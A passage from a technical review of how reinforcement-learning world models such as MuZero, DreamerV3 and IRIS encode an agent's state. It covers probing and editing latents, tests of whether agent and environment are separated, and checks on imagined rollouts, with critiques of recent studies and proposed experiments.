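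$Q$ is the current estimate of the action's value, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $\pi_\theta$ is its probability under the policy network. If that network gives one action a probability of 0.90 and another 0.01, the first starts with an exploration bonus 90 times as large. The policy network has learned to imitate the agent's past choices, and the model is most accurate for those choices. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that a search guided by the policy network encountered smaller prediction errors than one that treated all actions alike.

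He and colleagues removed this guidance by giving every action the same prior probability and replacing the value network with random play inside the model. Planning with the model still worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though far less well than with the true simulator, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The test was hard because the random play could run for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander, while training had covered only 10.

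Averaging also helps, because the search judges an action by the mean of many predicted values, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. In Go, Guei and colleagues found that the error of the mean was much smaller than that of single predictions. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors were consistently biased in one direction, though they stayed within a narrow range. Such errors do little harm if they are about the same for every action, since they leave the order of the actions unchanged. Guei and colleagues also argue theoretically that the search still converges on the best action, but their argument requires the average error to shrink towards zero, an assumption they base on the observed curves and do not prove.

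This protection has limits. Larger searches improved MuZero's play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors accumulated over deep unrolls.

Gomoku provides the clearest case of a latent that still predicts the outcome after the board has become hard to decode. The search tree sometimes continues past the end of a game, into positions that can't occur. The decoded boards there were blurry, but the predicted values still matched the game's result for about 10 further steps. An Atari latent could likewise support good decisions after the position of the paddle or of Pacman has become hard to decode.

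## Whether the model uses the state that a probe finds

A probe can also recover a position that the model never uses, which is the reverse of the Gomoku result. To test for this, researchers edit the latent so that the probe's output changes, run the rest of the model, and check whether its predictions change as they would if the agent had moved.

### Moving the agent inside the latent

The simplest edit shifts a latent $h$ along the weight vector $w$ of a linear probe. (Here $h$ can be any latent, not only Dreamer's memory.)

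$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat w, \qquad \hat w = \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The probe's output then changes by

$$w^\top h' - w^\top h = \alpha\,\lVert w\rVert$$

To move the decoded paddle position in Breakout by 5 pixels, a researcher therefore sets $\alpha = 5/\lVert w\rVert$. This formula guarantees that the probe's output shifts by 5 pixels, so only the model's own predictions can show whether it uses the decoded position.

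If the model uses this encoding, the next predicted frame should show the paddle 5 pixels further along and everything else unchanged. A few frames later, a ball that would have bounced off the paddle should miss it. An equally large shift in a random direction should have neither effect. If the predicted frames still show the paddle in its original position, the model does not use that direction at that layer, though it may still use the position in another form.

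A probe can decode a variable perfectly and still give the wrong direction for editing it. Suppose a latent holds two numbers, $p + n$ and $n$, where $p$ is the agent's position and $n$ is the brightness of the scene. A probe with weights $(1, -1)$ recovers $p$ exactly. But when the agent moves, only the first number changes, so the correct edit is along $(1, 0)$. An edit along the probe's weights would also darken the scene.

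### Shifting the paddle and the ball in IRIS

Zhang tried such edits on IRIS, a relative of Dreamer. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens, arranged in a 4-by-4 grid, and a ten-layer transformer predicts the next ones. The probes had given these linear R² scores for Breakout, each from the model's best layer:

| Variable | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle, horizontal | 0.9989 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
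| Score | 0.9998 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

A probe can read both the paddle and the game score almost perfectly from the pixels alone, so only the ball's results are informative. For the ball's horizontal position, a probe on IRIS's tokenizer alone reached 0.83, and training the transformer to predict the game raised this only to 0.85. Both models encoded the ball better in Pong, where linear probes scored 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

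Zhang shifted IRIS's hidden states at layer 5 along the probe directions for the paddle and the ball, then measured the change in the predicted token probabilities by KL divergence. The divergence rose with the size of the shift, with a correlation of 0.97 for the paddle and for both ball coordinates. At a shift of $\alpha = 40$, it was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, a ratio of about 16. Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these representations and relies more on the paddle's position than on the ball's. The paper reports no such edits for DIAMOND.

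The correlation is weak evidence for this conclusion. For small shifts, a standard approximation gives

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\alpha^2\;\hat w^\top F\,\hat w$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to each part of the latent. The direction only sets the constant. In any direction that affects the output at all, the divergence grows with $\alpha^2$. If the shift sizes are evenly spaced from zero upwards, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is $\sqrt{15}/4$, or about 0.97. A meaningless direction could therefore produce the same correlation as the paddle's.

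The 16-fold difference is more informative because it compares two directions at the same $\alpha$. But the same $\alpha$ can move the decoded paddle and the decoded ball by different distances, since their probes have weight vectors of different lengths. If the divergence grows with the square of the shift, a fourfold difference in distance would be enough to produce the 16-fold difference. The ball is also small, so moving it should change less of the picture.

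The effects look small. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, a divergence of 0.033 corresponds to changing those probabilities to about 63% and 37%, and 0.002 to about 53% and 47%. These divergences could be averages, in which case one token could have changed much more. A decoded frame would show whether the paddle had moved to the intended place, but Zhang reports neither decoded frames nor the effect of an equally large edit in a random direction. The experiment therefore shows that the edits change IRIS's output, but not that they change it as a moved paddle would.

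Zhang also replaced each of the 16 tokens in turn with zeros, an average or a random token. Replacing the token that covers the score and part of the bricks had the largest effect, with a divergence above 1.0 and about half of the predictions changed. This shows that IRIS depends on that region of the image, but not whether it depends on the score, the bricks or both.

### Comparison with a random direction

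Allchin included the missing control in the study of small recurrent agents described earlier. Because these agents have no world model, Allchin tested the effect on their actions, editing the network's activations to indicate a different state of the hidden machine and checking whether the agent's preferred action changed to the one predicted from the machine's rules. In seven agents trained with an extra loss for predicting the hidden state, the action changed as predicted in 32–68% of cases, compared with 0–21% for random edits of the same size.

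Results were more mixed for agents trained on reward alone. On a task where the sequence has to end in 101, the predicted change occurred in 4–47% of cases across five training runs, compared with 4–7% for random edits. Two runs did no better than random edits, even though the hidden state could be decoded on this task.

### Comparison with an edited simulator

A stricter test makes the same change in the simulator and compares the two results. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, do this with two scores. Let $\hat o^*$ be the model's prediction after the edit, $\hat o$ its prediction without it, $o^*$ the edited simulator's next frame and $o$ the unedited simulator's. The first score uses only the part of the output where $o^*$ and $o$ differ, with $d(\cdot,\cdot)$ for the root-mean-square error there:

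$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d(\hat o^*, o) - d(\hat o^*, o^*)}{d(\hat o^*, o) + d(\hat o^*, o^*)}$$

It is −1 if the prediction matches the unedited frame and +1 if it matches the edited one. In Breakout, the relevant pixels would be those where the paddle was and those where it should now be, so the large background couldn't hide a failure. The second score covers the whole output and penalises an edit that moves the paddle but spoils the rest of the picture:

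$$\text{Edit Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat o^*, o^*)}{\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat o, o^*)}$$

A value of 0 means the edit was no better than leaving the latent unchanged. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if its index is at least 0.4 and its fidelity is at least 0.25.

They trained transformers on the board game Othello and on Rayworld, in which two discs drift across a plane and the model sees a one-dimensional image made by 128 rays. In Othello the edit flips one piece, and in Rayworld it moves one disc somewhere else. They compared edits along a linear probe's directions with an "inverse map", a network trained to compute a latent from the simulator's state. The table gives the share of the baseline error that the linear probe removed (equal to R² in Rayworld), followed by the index and fidelity of each kind of edit:

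| Environment | Probe score | Edit with probe | Edit with inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 0.975 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.62 |
| Othello without flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 / 0.00 | −0.93 / −0.01 |
| Rayworld | 0.872 | −0.10 / 0.04 | 0.59 / 0.66 |

In Othello without flipping, the probe scores perfectly, but no edit to the state it finds works. Pieces never change colour, and each square always receives the same colour, so the model never needs to represent colour separately. The probe also scores 1.000 on an untrained network. Breakout's paddle raises a similar doubt about whether the model uses what the probe finds, because the input alone gives a nearly perfect score.

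In Rayworld, changing the latent so that the linear probe gave exactly the new position did not move the disc in the predicted frame. The inverse map did move the disc in the same model, so a suitable latent existed. But it apparently worked by writing a rough version of the next image, which the network had already begun to form by its third layer. A successful edit therefore shows that changing the latent can control the prediction, but not that the model stores the disc's coordinates.

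The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. In the Othello network, edits worked best after the fourth and fifth of the eight blocks and failed from the sixth onward. An edit at a single layer, like Zhang's, could miss the place where the model uses a variable.

Brodjian and colleagues suggest that Rayworld's model could predict the next image without representing where the discs were in the plane. To test this, they retrained a version with 8 rays to draw each frame from a changing viewpoint, which was given to the model only after it had computed its latent. The latent now had to work for any viewpoint, which made it more useful to encode the positions themselves. The index for probe edits rose from 0.21 to 0.55.

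Their main tests cover a single predicted step. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, edited a recurrent model once and then let it run for 12 steps without observations. Their model tracked two colliding objects from noisy numerical readings, using a latent of 192 numbers. They changed an object's velocity in the simulator, recorded how the latent changed, and repeated this 1,024 times. They then found the few directions that accounted for most of these changes, rather than using a probe's weights. This avoids the problem in the brightness example because it measures how the latent moves when the object's state changes.

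Four directions in the latent state were enough for velocity edits. On three newly trained models, 71–100% of test cases met all the criteria, and two of the three models passed the overall test. Random edits of equal size passed on none. Position edits failed the comparison with control edits, so an improvement in the predicted path was not evidence of a specific effect. The study differs from Dreamer in that no agent controlled either object and the main models had trained on examples of the velocity changes used in the test.

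### Edits inside DreamerV3

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, edited DreamerV3's imagined rollouts. They gave the model 64 real frames, let it imagine four steps, edited the fifth and let it continue for eight more. At the edited step, they changed the numbers that set the prior's probabilities and left the memory $h$ unchanged. Adding a small vector to $z$ directly would have produced something the model never encounters, because $z$ is a sample of categories.

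Their edits were meant to correct errors in the imagined state, not to move the agent to a new place. As a reference, they replaced the prior's numbers with those computed from the real frame. In Cartpole, they measured how well the predicted body overlapped with the real one. In Crafter, they measured the accuracy of the map tiles, which says little about the player's own state. The table shows the gain over an unedited prediction in percentage points, first at the edited step and then averaged over the next eight:

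| Edit to DreamerV3 | Cartpole | Crafter |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, inverted to reach the target | −0.16 / −0.03 | +0.28 / +0.19 |
| Probe, normalised directions | +0.19 / +0.54 | −0.01 / +0.32 |
| Editor trained on image error | +2.57 / +3.22 | −0.21 / −0.12 |
| Values from the real frame | +0.52 / +0.92 | +2.71 / +1.24 |

The probe edits helped very little, and Yao and colleagues caution that many of the small effects in the study are statistically indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't show that DreamerV3 ignores the decoded position of the cart and pole, because in Cartpole even the values from the real frame improved the overlap by only half a point, so the edits could not have helped much. The trained editor did better, perhaps because it learned to compensate for errors that remained in $h$.

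The comparison is clearer in Crafter, where one of the other fitted editors made DreamerV3's predictions worse, while an edit of the same size towards the real frame's values improved them. The fitted edit was large enough to help but pointed in the wrong direction. Across all three models and tasks, 25 of 90 combinations of model, task and editor helped on validation data but did harm on new episodes or levels. An edit that works on the data used to develop it therefore needs to be tested on separate data.

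To trace how an edit affects later predictions, Yao and colleagues also reset either $z$ or $h$ to its unedited value one step after the edit. Most of the later effect survived when they reset $z$ but disappeared when they reset $h$. The memory $h$ therefore carries the change forward, although the edit enters through $z$. A more direct test for the cart would change both $z$ and $h$ to represent a known displacement, then compare the imagined frames with frames from a simulator in which the cart has moved by that amount.

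*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) intervened on the network's parameters instead. It found small subnetworks that preserved full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. Edits based on these subnetworks changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. This is good evidence that a small part of DreamerV3 can control what the agent does, but it doesn't show what the subnetwork represents, which could be the agent's position, a remembered goal or a rule for choosing actions.

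### A test for MuZero

MuZero produces no images, so a researcher has to judge an edit to its latent state by the policy, value and reward that MuZero then predicts. In Breakout, the edit could shift the decoded paddle position left or right when the ball is about to reach the paddle. A shift away from the ball should lower the predicted value, but so might any edit that disrupts the latent. The policy is a more specific check. If the paddle starts directly under the ball, a shift to the left should make MuZero favour moving right, and a shift to the right should make it favour moving left. General disruption is unlikely to produce this pattern consistently. The experiment would first need a position probe for MuZero's frozen latents.

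## Whether latents separate the agent from its environment

An edit that moves the paddle in Breakout is a clean test only if it leaves the ball where it was. That depends on how the latent stores the two positions in relation to each other, which two good probe scores don't reveal. Papers on world models often claim that a latent "separates" or "disentangles" the agent from its environment, and they can mean any of four things, listed here from weakest to strongest:

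1. Both are decodable. One probe recovers the agent's position, and another recovers the object's.
2. They have different directions. Moving the agent always shifts the latent along one direction, and moving the object always shifts it along another.
3. Edits are independent. Shifting the latent along the weights of the agent's probe changes the agent's decoded position but not the object's.
4. Each has its own variables. Some numbers in the latent depend only on the agent and others only on the object, usually because the architecture assigns them that way.

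Suppose that an agent at position $x_A$ and a ball at position $x_B$ move along a line, and that the latent consists of two numbers. Each of these latents contains both positions exactly:

| Latent | Decodable | Different directions | Independent edits | Own variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_A,\ x_B + x_A^2)$ | yes | no | no | no |
| $(x_A + x_B,\ x_B)$ | yes | yes | no | no |
| $(x_A + x_B,\ x_A - x_B)$ | yes | yes | yes | no |
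| $(x_A,\ x_B)$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If the latent is $(x_A, x_B + x_A^2)$, a nonlinear probe can recover the ball's position by subtracting the square of the first number from the second. But moving the agent does not shift the latent in a fixed direction, because a step from 2 to 3 raises the second number by 5 and a step from 3 to 4 raises it by 7.

The latent $(x_A + x_B, x_B)$ has the same form as the earlier example with position and brightness. Editing it along the agent's probe weights, $(1,-1)$, therefore moves the decoded agent and also moves the decoded ball half as far in the opposite direction.

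With $(x_A + x_B, x_A - x_B)$, the probe weights for the agent and the ball are perpendicular and this problem disappears, although both numbers still mix the agent and the ball. But the weights would no longer be perpendicular if the second number were doubled, even though the next layer of the network could halve it again.

### Why prediction does not require separation

Take the latent $(u, v)$ with $u = x_A + x_B$ and $v = x_A - x_B$. It has lost nothing, because $x_A = (u+v)/2$ and $x_B = (u-v)/2$. If the agent moves by $a$ and the ball rolls one cell to the right at each step, the mixed latent is also just as easy to predict:

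$$x_A' = x_A + a,\quad x_B' = x_B + 1 \qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad u' = u + a + 1,\quad v' = v + a - 1$$

With the agent at 2 and the ball at 5, the mixed latent is $(7,-3)$. If the agent steps right, the next latent is $(9,-3)$, which gives the correct positions, 3 and 6.

The same holds for much larger models. Let $s$ be a latent that keeps the agent and the objects apart, $g$ the dynamics function, and $d$ any network that takes the latent as input, such as a decoder or a value network. For any invertible matrix $M$, the mixed latent $z = Ms$ works equally well with the functions

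$$\tilde g(z,a) = M\,g(M^{-1}z,\,a) \qquad \tilde d(z) = d(M^{-1}z)$$

A neural network can build $M^{-1}$ into its first layer, which leaves every predicted image, reward, policy and value unchanged. Losses on those predictions therefore can't favour the separated latent. Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018) make a similar point in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*: compressing an image often forces an autoencoder to extract the main factors behind it, but doesn't necessarily disentangle them.

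Dreamer's categorical variables slightly favor storing independent uncertainties in different variables, because the model samples each variable independently. Suppose the agent is certainly at 2 and the ball is at either 5 or 6. The mixed latent, which stores the sum and difference of the two positions, should then be $(7,-3)$ or $(8,-4)$. Independent samples would also produce $(7,-4)$ and $(8,-3)$, which put the agent at 1.5 or 2.5. The same preference applies to two enemies, so it isn't specific to the agent.

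### Why controllable does not mean own

Actions seem to offer a way to find the agent, since its body responds to them. Thomas and colleagues turned this idea into a training objective without any reward from the game. The agent picks a change $\phi$ that it will try to bring about in its latent, acts, and then receives the score

$$S(h,\phi) = \mathbb E\left[\log \frac{A(h',h,\phi)}{\mathbb E_{\varphi}[A(h',h,\varphi)]}\right]$$

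Here $h$ and $h'$ are the latents before and after acting, and $A$ measures how well the actual change matches the intended one. The score is high when the actual change matches $\phi$ better than it matches the other changes $\varphi$ the agent could have attempted.

In a small maze, with an added image reconstruction loss, the method learned a two-number latent in which the agent's horizontal and vertical positions had perpendicular directions. In another test, four actions moved one handwritten digit and four others moved a second digit. The method recovered all four coordinates, but nothing in them marks either digit as the agent's body. In a maze with a switch, one learned behaviour was to walk to the switch and toggle it repeatedly. Thomas and colleagues describe their algorithm as unstable, but even a perfect version would find what the agent can change, including the switch.

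Controllability is an unreliable test of what belongs to the agent. An agent can control a box by pushing it, like the kicked ball mentioned earlier, but the box is not part of the agent. Hunger in Crafter is part of the agent's own state, yet it grows whichever way the player walks. A falling body also keeps moving whatever its motors do. The test is even less useful under an egocentric view, because the screen position of every visible object depends on the action. For example, one step to the right shifts every tree on the screen to the left.

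One could require that a body part respond to actions wherever it is. This would exclude a box, which responds only on contact, but not the pole on CartPole's cart, and it would still miss hunger. Finding the agent's own state therefore takes further information, such as an outline of the body or readings from its joints.

### What researchers have measured in Dreamer-type latents

Most of the evidence on ordinary Dreamer latents concerns what can be decoded from them. In *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation*, Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2024) trained a Dreamer-style model with discrete latents on Reacher and on a task in which a robot arm must move a cube to a target. For each task, they collected a million steps of data and trained for 250,000 gradient steps. They then measured the error in the positions that the model's own decoder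 reconstructed.

The decoder reconstructed the arm's tip and the cube accurately. It also reconstructed the target accurately when the simulator drew it in the image, but much less accurately when the model received only the target's coordinates. In that case, the agent also struggled to solve the task. In Reacher, the latent can therefore lose most of the target's position when that position is only a few numbers in the input.

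Ferraro and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction loss, which gives more weight to whatever covers more pixels. A target's coordinates add at most three numbers to the loss, whereas a disc 5 pixels across adds about 60 colour values. When they shrank the disc below that size, the model predicted its position poorly. Giving the target's coordinates a much larger weight in the loss helped, though the best weight may differ between tasks.

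Ferraro and colleagues found slightly smaller errors with FOCUS, a related model that has a separate latent for each object. But FOCUS computes these latents from a single shared latent, which may still mix the objects. The study also reports only one moving part per task, the arm's tip in Reacher and the cube in the other task, so it doesn't compare the arm and the cube in the same task.

Jha and colleagues made a second measurement, on the tokenizer of a Dreamer 4-style model. They rendered the same simulator states with two different backgrounds, encoded both versions, and compared the latents. They divided the latent into four equal parts and found that two of them contained 44% of the change in one task and 46% in the other, so the background affected both halves almost equally. This shows only that the background isn't confined to one of those halves. An arbitrary division would probably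 give about the same result even if the background had its own direction in the latent space.

No published study appears to have measured whether DreamerV3 or MuZero gives the agent and an object different directions, or whether edits to one leave the other alone. For linear probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, the second question takes one line of arithmetic. When an edit along $w_A$ moves the decoded agent by one unit, the decoded object moves by

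$$\frac{w_B^\top w_A}{\lVert w_A\rVert^2}$$

In the example $(x_A + x_B, x_B)$ above, where $w_B = (0,1)$, this is $-1/2$. A result near zero should be compared with a baseline, because random directions in a large space are almost perpendicular. In DreamerV3's probing vector of 1,536 numbers, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.026. The edited latent should also go through the model's dynamics and decoder, as in the interventions described earlier, to check that the predicted object stays in place.

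The data for such a test should include agents and objects in unrelated positions. If the agent spends most of its time pushing a box, their positions might have a correlation of 0.9. A linear probe could then predict the box's position with an R² of 0.81 from a latent that contained only the agent's position.

### Training with a mask of the robot's body

Some researchers supply the missing information directly, as a mask that marks which pixels belong to the robot. Gmelin, Bahl and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RL via Disentangled Environment and Agent Representations*, use it in a method called SEAR. They built SEAR on DrQ-v2, which learns to act from images without a world model. The encoder's output consists of two vectors, $z_R$ for the robot and $z$ for the scene. One decoder predicts the mask $M$ from $z_R$, and another reconstructs the whole image $X$ from $z$:

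$$L_{\text{SEAR}} = L_{\text{critic}} + c_1\lVert X - D(z)\rVert^2 + c_2\,L_{\text{mask}}(M, z_R)$$

SEAR matched or outperformed earlier methods on ten tasks with a simulated robot arm, and its performance fell little with noisy or approximate masks. Adding the mask to the input image instead worked less well on the two tasks where Gmelin and colleagues tried it. Performance also dropped when they kept the mask loss but didn't split the latent. This suggests that the split helps learning, but they evaluated the method by how well the robots learned their tasks, which doesn't show that the two vectors hold different information. The scene vector $z$ has to reconstruct the whole image, including the robot, so training encourages both vectors to encode the robot's position.

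Pore, Muradore and Dall'Alba (2024), in *DEAR*, drop the image reconstruction and add a penalty that pushes the agent vector $z_A$ and the environment vector $z_E$ towards being perpendicular:

$$L_{\text{DEAR}} = L_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{mask}}(M, z_A) + \beta\,\lvert\cos(z_A, z_E)\rvert$$

On three control tasks with distracting backgrounds, DEAR was reportedly at least 25% more sample-efficient than SEAR, meaning it needed less experience to learn. In two kitchen tasks with a robot arm, the gain over the comparison methods was about 10%.

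Pore and colleagues do measure separation, but they use the cosine between the agent and environment vectors, which training already pushes towards zero. A cosine of zero also doesn't rule out duplicate information. If $x$ is the robot's position, the vectors $z_A = (x, 0)$ and $z_E = (0, x)$ are always perpendicular, yet each fully encodes the position. A better check would be to train a probe to predict the robot's joint angles from $z_E$. If it succeeded, the environment vector would still contain information about the robot, whatever the cosine. They did not train a world model either, so their results, like SEAR's, don't show whether imagined latents would keep the split.

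### Splitting a change by its cause

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DWM*, add a separation loss to LeWM and to DINO-WM, a model that predicts the features of a frozen image encoder. They divide each change in the latent into two parts. The world effect is the change that would be expected if the agent did nothing, and the action effect is the rest:

$$\Delta z_{\text{world}} = \mathbb E[z_{t+1} \mid \text{history},\ a_t = 0] - z_t \qquad \Delta z_{\text{action}} = \Delta z - \Delta z_{\text{world}}$$

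During training, the researchers add an extra output, the world head, which receives the same internal state as the normal prediction. One loss trains the world head's output to stay the same when the action is swapped for one from another example, but to differ between situations. A second loss pushes that output to be perpendicular to the rest of the prediction. After training, the researchers remove the world head and plan with the normal prediction alone.

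To test DWM, they modified three tasks so that things move by themselves. Gravity pulls the block in PushT-W and the arm in Reacher-W, and a constant drift carries the agent in TwoRoom-W. The table shows how often planning succeeded:

| Task | LeWM, original task | LeWM, modified task | LeWM with DWM, modified task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 94.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Reacher | 82.0% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
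| TwoRoom | 94.0% | 60.0% | 76.7% |

Training on more examples of inaction didn't produce the same benefit. When Zhang and colleagues retrained LeWM on PushT-W with zero actions in 30% of the frames, it succeeded in 30% of cases. Adding DWM to DINO-WM raised success by an average of 10.2 percentage points.

They also tested the split by holding the history fixed, trying different actions, and comparing how much each output varied. The world head's variance was 0.2% of the normal prediction's in PushT-W, 0.5% in TwoRoom-W and 1.1% in Reacher-W. The world head's output therefore barely depends on the action, including on recordings kept out of training.

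But a world head that ignores the action does not necessarily predict what would happen without one. Neither extra loss compares its output with the result of a zero action, and the real effects of the action and the environment need not be perpendicular. In TwoRoom-W, for example, the agent can walk in the direction of the drift. A more direct test would run the simulator with a zero action from many states and compare the resulting latents with the world head's output.

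Even a perfect result would separate effects by their cause rather than separate the agent from its environment. In Reacher-W, the arm sags under gravity, and DWM counts this movement of the agent's own body as a world effect. In PushT-W, when the agent pushes the block, DWM counts the block's extra movement as an action effect. Zhang and colleagues chose this division because both kinds of effect can act on the same object.

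### CausalDreamer's four groups

CausalDreamer, the October 2026 model by Jha and colleagues, assigns separate variables to different kinds of information. It keeps the Dreamer 4-style tokenizer frozen and re-encodes its 4,096 numbers as four groups of 1,024:

| | Relevant to reward | Irrelevant to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | $Z^{AR}$ | $Z^{A\bar R}$ |
| Uncontrollable | $Z^{\bar A R}$ | $Z^{\bar A\bar R}$ |

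Four networks compute the groups. Each receives the whole tokenizer latent $V_t$, and those for the two controllable groups also receive the previous action. One loss requires all four groups together to reconstruct $V_t$, and another requires the two reward-relevant groups to predict the reward:

$$L = \lVert Q(Z^{AR}, Z^{\bar A R}, Z^{A\bar R}, Z^{\bar A\bar R}) - V_t\rVert^2 + 0.1\,L_{\text{reward}}(Z^{AR}, Z^{\bar A R})$$

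$Q$ is the decoder. Jha and colleagues then fine-tune the existing dynamics model to predict the four groups instead of the original latent.

They measured planning on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, with 20 episodes per task:

| Tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 familiar tasks | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| 6 altered versions | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| 4 new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

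The gain on familiar tasks is 14%, but both models score much closer to random play than to the expert. Most of the gain comes from one task, in which a robot finger turns an object. Without that task, the average gain falls from 0.024 to 0.008. Further training alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, since a model fine-tuned for equally long on the original latent scored 0.167, though on fewer episodes. Among the altered tasks, CausalDreamer did better on all three with a new background or object and worse on all three with a new maze. In the new environments, neither model did meaningfully better than random play. The paper includes no significance tests.

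Jha and colleagues tested separation with the background experiment described above. In CausalDreamer, 79% and 74% of the change fell into the two reward-irrelevant groups, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding half of the tokenizer's latent. This is evidence that the model keeps much of an irrelevant background out of the groups that predict reward, although 21–26% of the change still falls in them.

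The experiment doesn't test the division between controllable and uncontrollable groups, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they never checked whether the controllable groups capture the effect of the action. The design doesn't guarantee that they do. The networks for the uncontrollable groups don't receive the action, but they receive the whole tokenizer latent, which encodes an image of the robot after it has moved. They can therefore encode the robot's new position, and no loss penalises them for doing so. During fine-tuning, the dynamics model also uses the action to predict all four groups.

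### Probing each group for every variable

A probe can test whether latents separate the agent from its environment by trying to recover the agent's state from variables meant to describe something else. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) come close to this test in *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*. Their model, MIST-WM, is based on DreamerV3 and learns a mask over Dreamer's latent that keeps the numbers needed to predict reward and suppresses the rest. In a simulated task with a robot gripper and cubes, they assigned the latent's numbers to groups, one for each simulator variable, then probed every group for every variable.

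They report a nearly one-to-one match for the position and orientation of the cube and the gripper. A separated latent should produce this pattern, with the gripper's group predicting the gripper well and the cube poorly. The matching groups had an R² of 1.00 for the cube's position, 0.86 for the gripper's position, 0.69 for the gripper's orientation and 0.21 for how far the gripper was open, so the model encoded its own gripper less completely than the cube.

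When Feng and colleagues trained on random behaviour instead of the agent's own exploration, R² for the gripper's position fell sharply to 0.48, while the cube's stayed at 0.92.

It is unclear how much of the separation comes from MIST-WM's additions. The encoder stays frozen while the mask is trained, and the mask can only rescale or suppress each number in the latent. It can't turn the mixed latent $(7,-3)$ from the earlier example back into the positions 2 and 5. If the groups are separate, DreamerV3 must already have stored the gripper and the cube largely in different numbers. That would be notable, because Feng and colleagues describe Dreamer's numbers as possibly arbitrary mixtures. But this remains an inference, because their probing results don't include plain DreamerV3. Running the same group-by-group probe on it would settle the question.

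### A direct test on a humanoid robot

Unlike these experiments, *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can pick out its own body. A fixed camera films a robot with 29 joints from the front. In each frame, a separate segmentation program outlines the robot and a second body, which is either a person or another robot. The model receives both outlines and the robot's joint angles and heading, and has to choose the outline that belongs to the robot.

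One network turns the joint angles and heading into a vector $f_{\text{state}}$, and another turns each outline into a vector $f_k$. The model chooses the outline with the larger similarity:

$$\hat k = \arg\max_{k \in \{1,2\}} f_{\text{state}}^\top f_k$$

The model trains without labels for the correct outline, which are used only to score the result. It learns to match the robot's joint angles to one of the outlines in the current frame better than to those in frames from other moments.

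The model chose correctly in 99.69% of test cases with a person and 99.50% with an identical robot, compared with 50% for guessing. The identical-robot result matters more, because the model could have told a robot from a person by shape alone. Chen and colleagues also removed the outlines' position and size in the image, so the model couldn't learn where the robot usually stands. After training, the joint angles matched the robot's outline from the same moment much better than its outlines from other moments, so the model uses the current pose and not just a robot's general shape.

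They then used the chosen outlines to train a second model, which predicts from the robot's joint angles the space its body occupies. The overlap between its predicted outlines and the true ones was 0.902, where 1 is perfect. Training on perfectly labelled outlines gave the same score. Mislabelling the two bodies in the training data made the model less accurate. The overlap fell to 0.867 when they deliberately swapped the bodies in 10% of the examples, and to 0.107 when they swapped them in half.

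The test is easier because the segmentation program has already separated the two bodies, so the model only has to choose between them. In the simulated two-robot scenes, the researchers also paired robots at random, so the other robot seldom had a similar pose. Chen and colleagues say they kept training and test frames apart, but not whether they kept whole recordings apart, so very similar frames may appear in both sets.

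A version for Dreamer or MuZero could use a game with two identical characters. The agent controls one, and independent random actions move the other. The game randomly chooses which one the agent controls at the start of each episode. After a few steps, a probe on the latent has to identify the agent's character. This is impossible from a single image but soon becomes possible by comparing each character's movements with the agent's actions. If both characters choose among four directions at random, the chance that they make the same four moves in a row is about 0.4%.

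The random assignment is essential because in an ordinary game the agent's character always looks the same or starts on the same side. The dynamics network can then store in its weights which character responds to actions, and the latent doesn't need to contain this information. When the assignment changes from episode to episode, Dreamer needs the information in the latent to predict which character the next action will move. MuZero has a reason to store it only if the choice of character affects reward. A high probe score would show that the latent identifies the agent's character, even if it still mixes the two characters' coordinates.

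## Whether imagined rollouts keep the agent's state consistent

Dreamer trains its actor on imagined latents, so the encoded latent must contain the agent's position, and that position must change correctly with each imagined step. The model receives no new images during imagination to correct a mistake, so an error at one step carries over to the next.

### Comparing an imagined trajectory with the real one

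The test needs a recorded episode with the simulator's true state at every step. The researcher encodes the situation at step $t$, then gives the dynamics network the recorded actions one at a time, but no more images. A probe $p$ decodes the agent's own state from each imagined latent $\hat z_{t+k}$, and the researcher compares the result with the true state $s_{t+k}$:

$$E_k = \lvert\, p(\hat z_{t+k}) - s_{t+k} \,\rvert$$

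The imagined rollout has to use the recorded actions. If the agent's policy chose new actions inside the model, the agent's imagined position could differ from the recorded one even if the model made no errors.

Interpreting $E_k$ requires two comparisons. The same probe's error on the encoded latent for step $t+k$ shows how much of $E_k$ comes from the probe. The error from assuming the body never moved shows how hard the task was, because most bodies move little in a fraction of a second.

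Suppose a model starts with the correct position, but its estimate of the velocity is off by 0.1 m/s and stays off. The position error after $t$ seconds is

$$0.1\ \text{m/s} \times t$$

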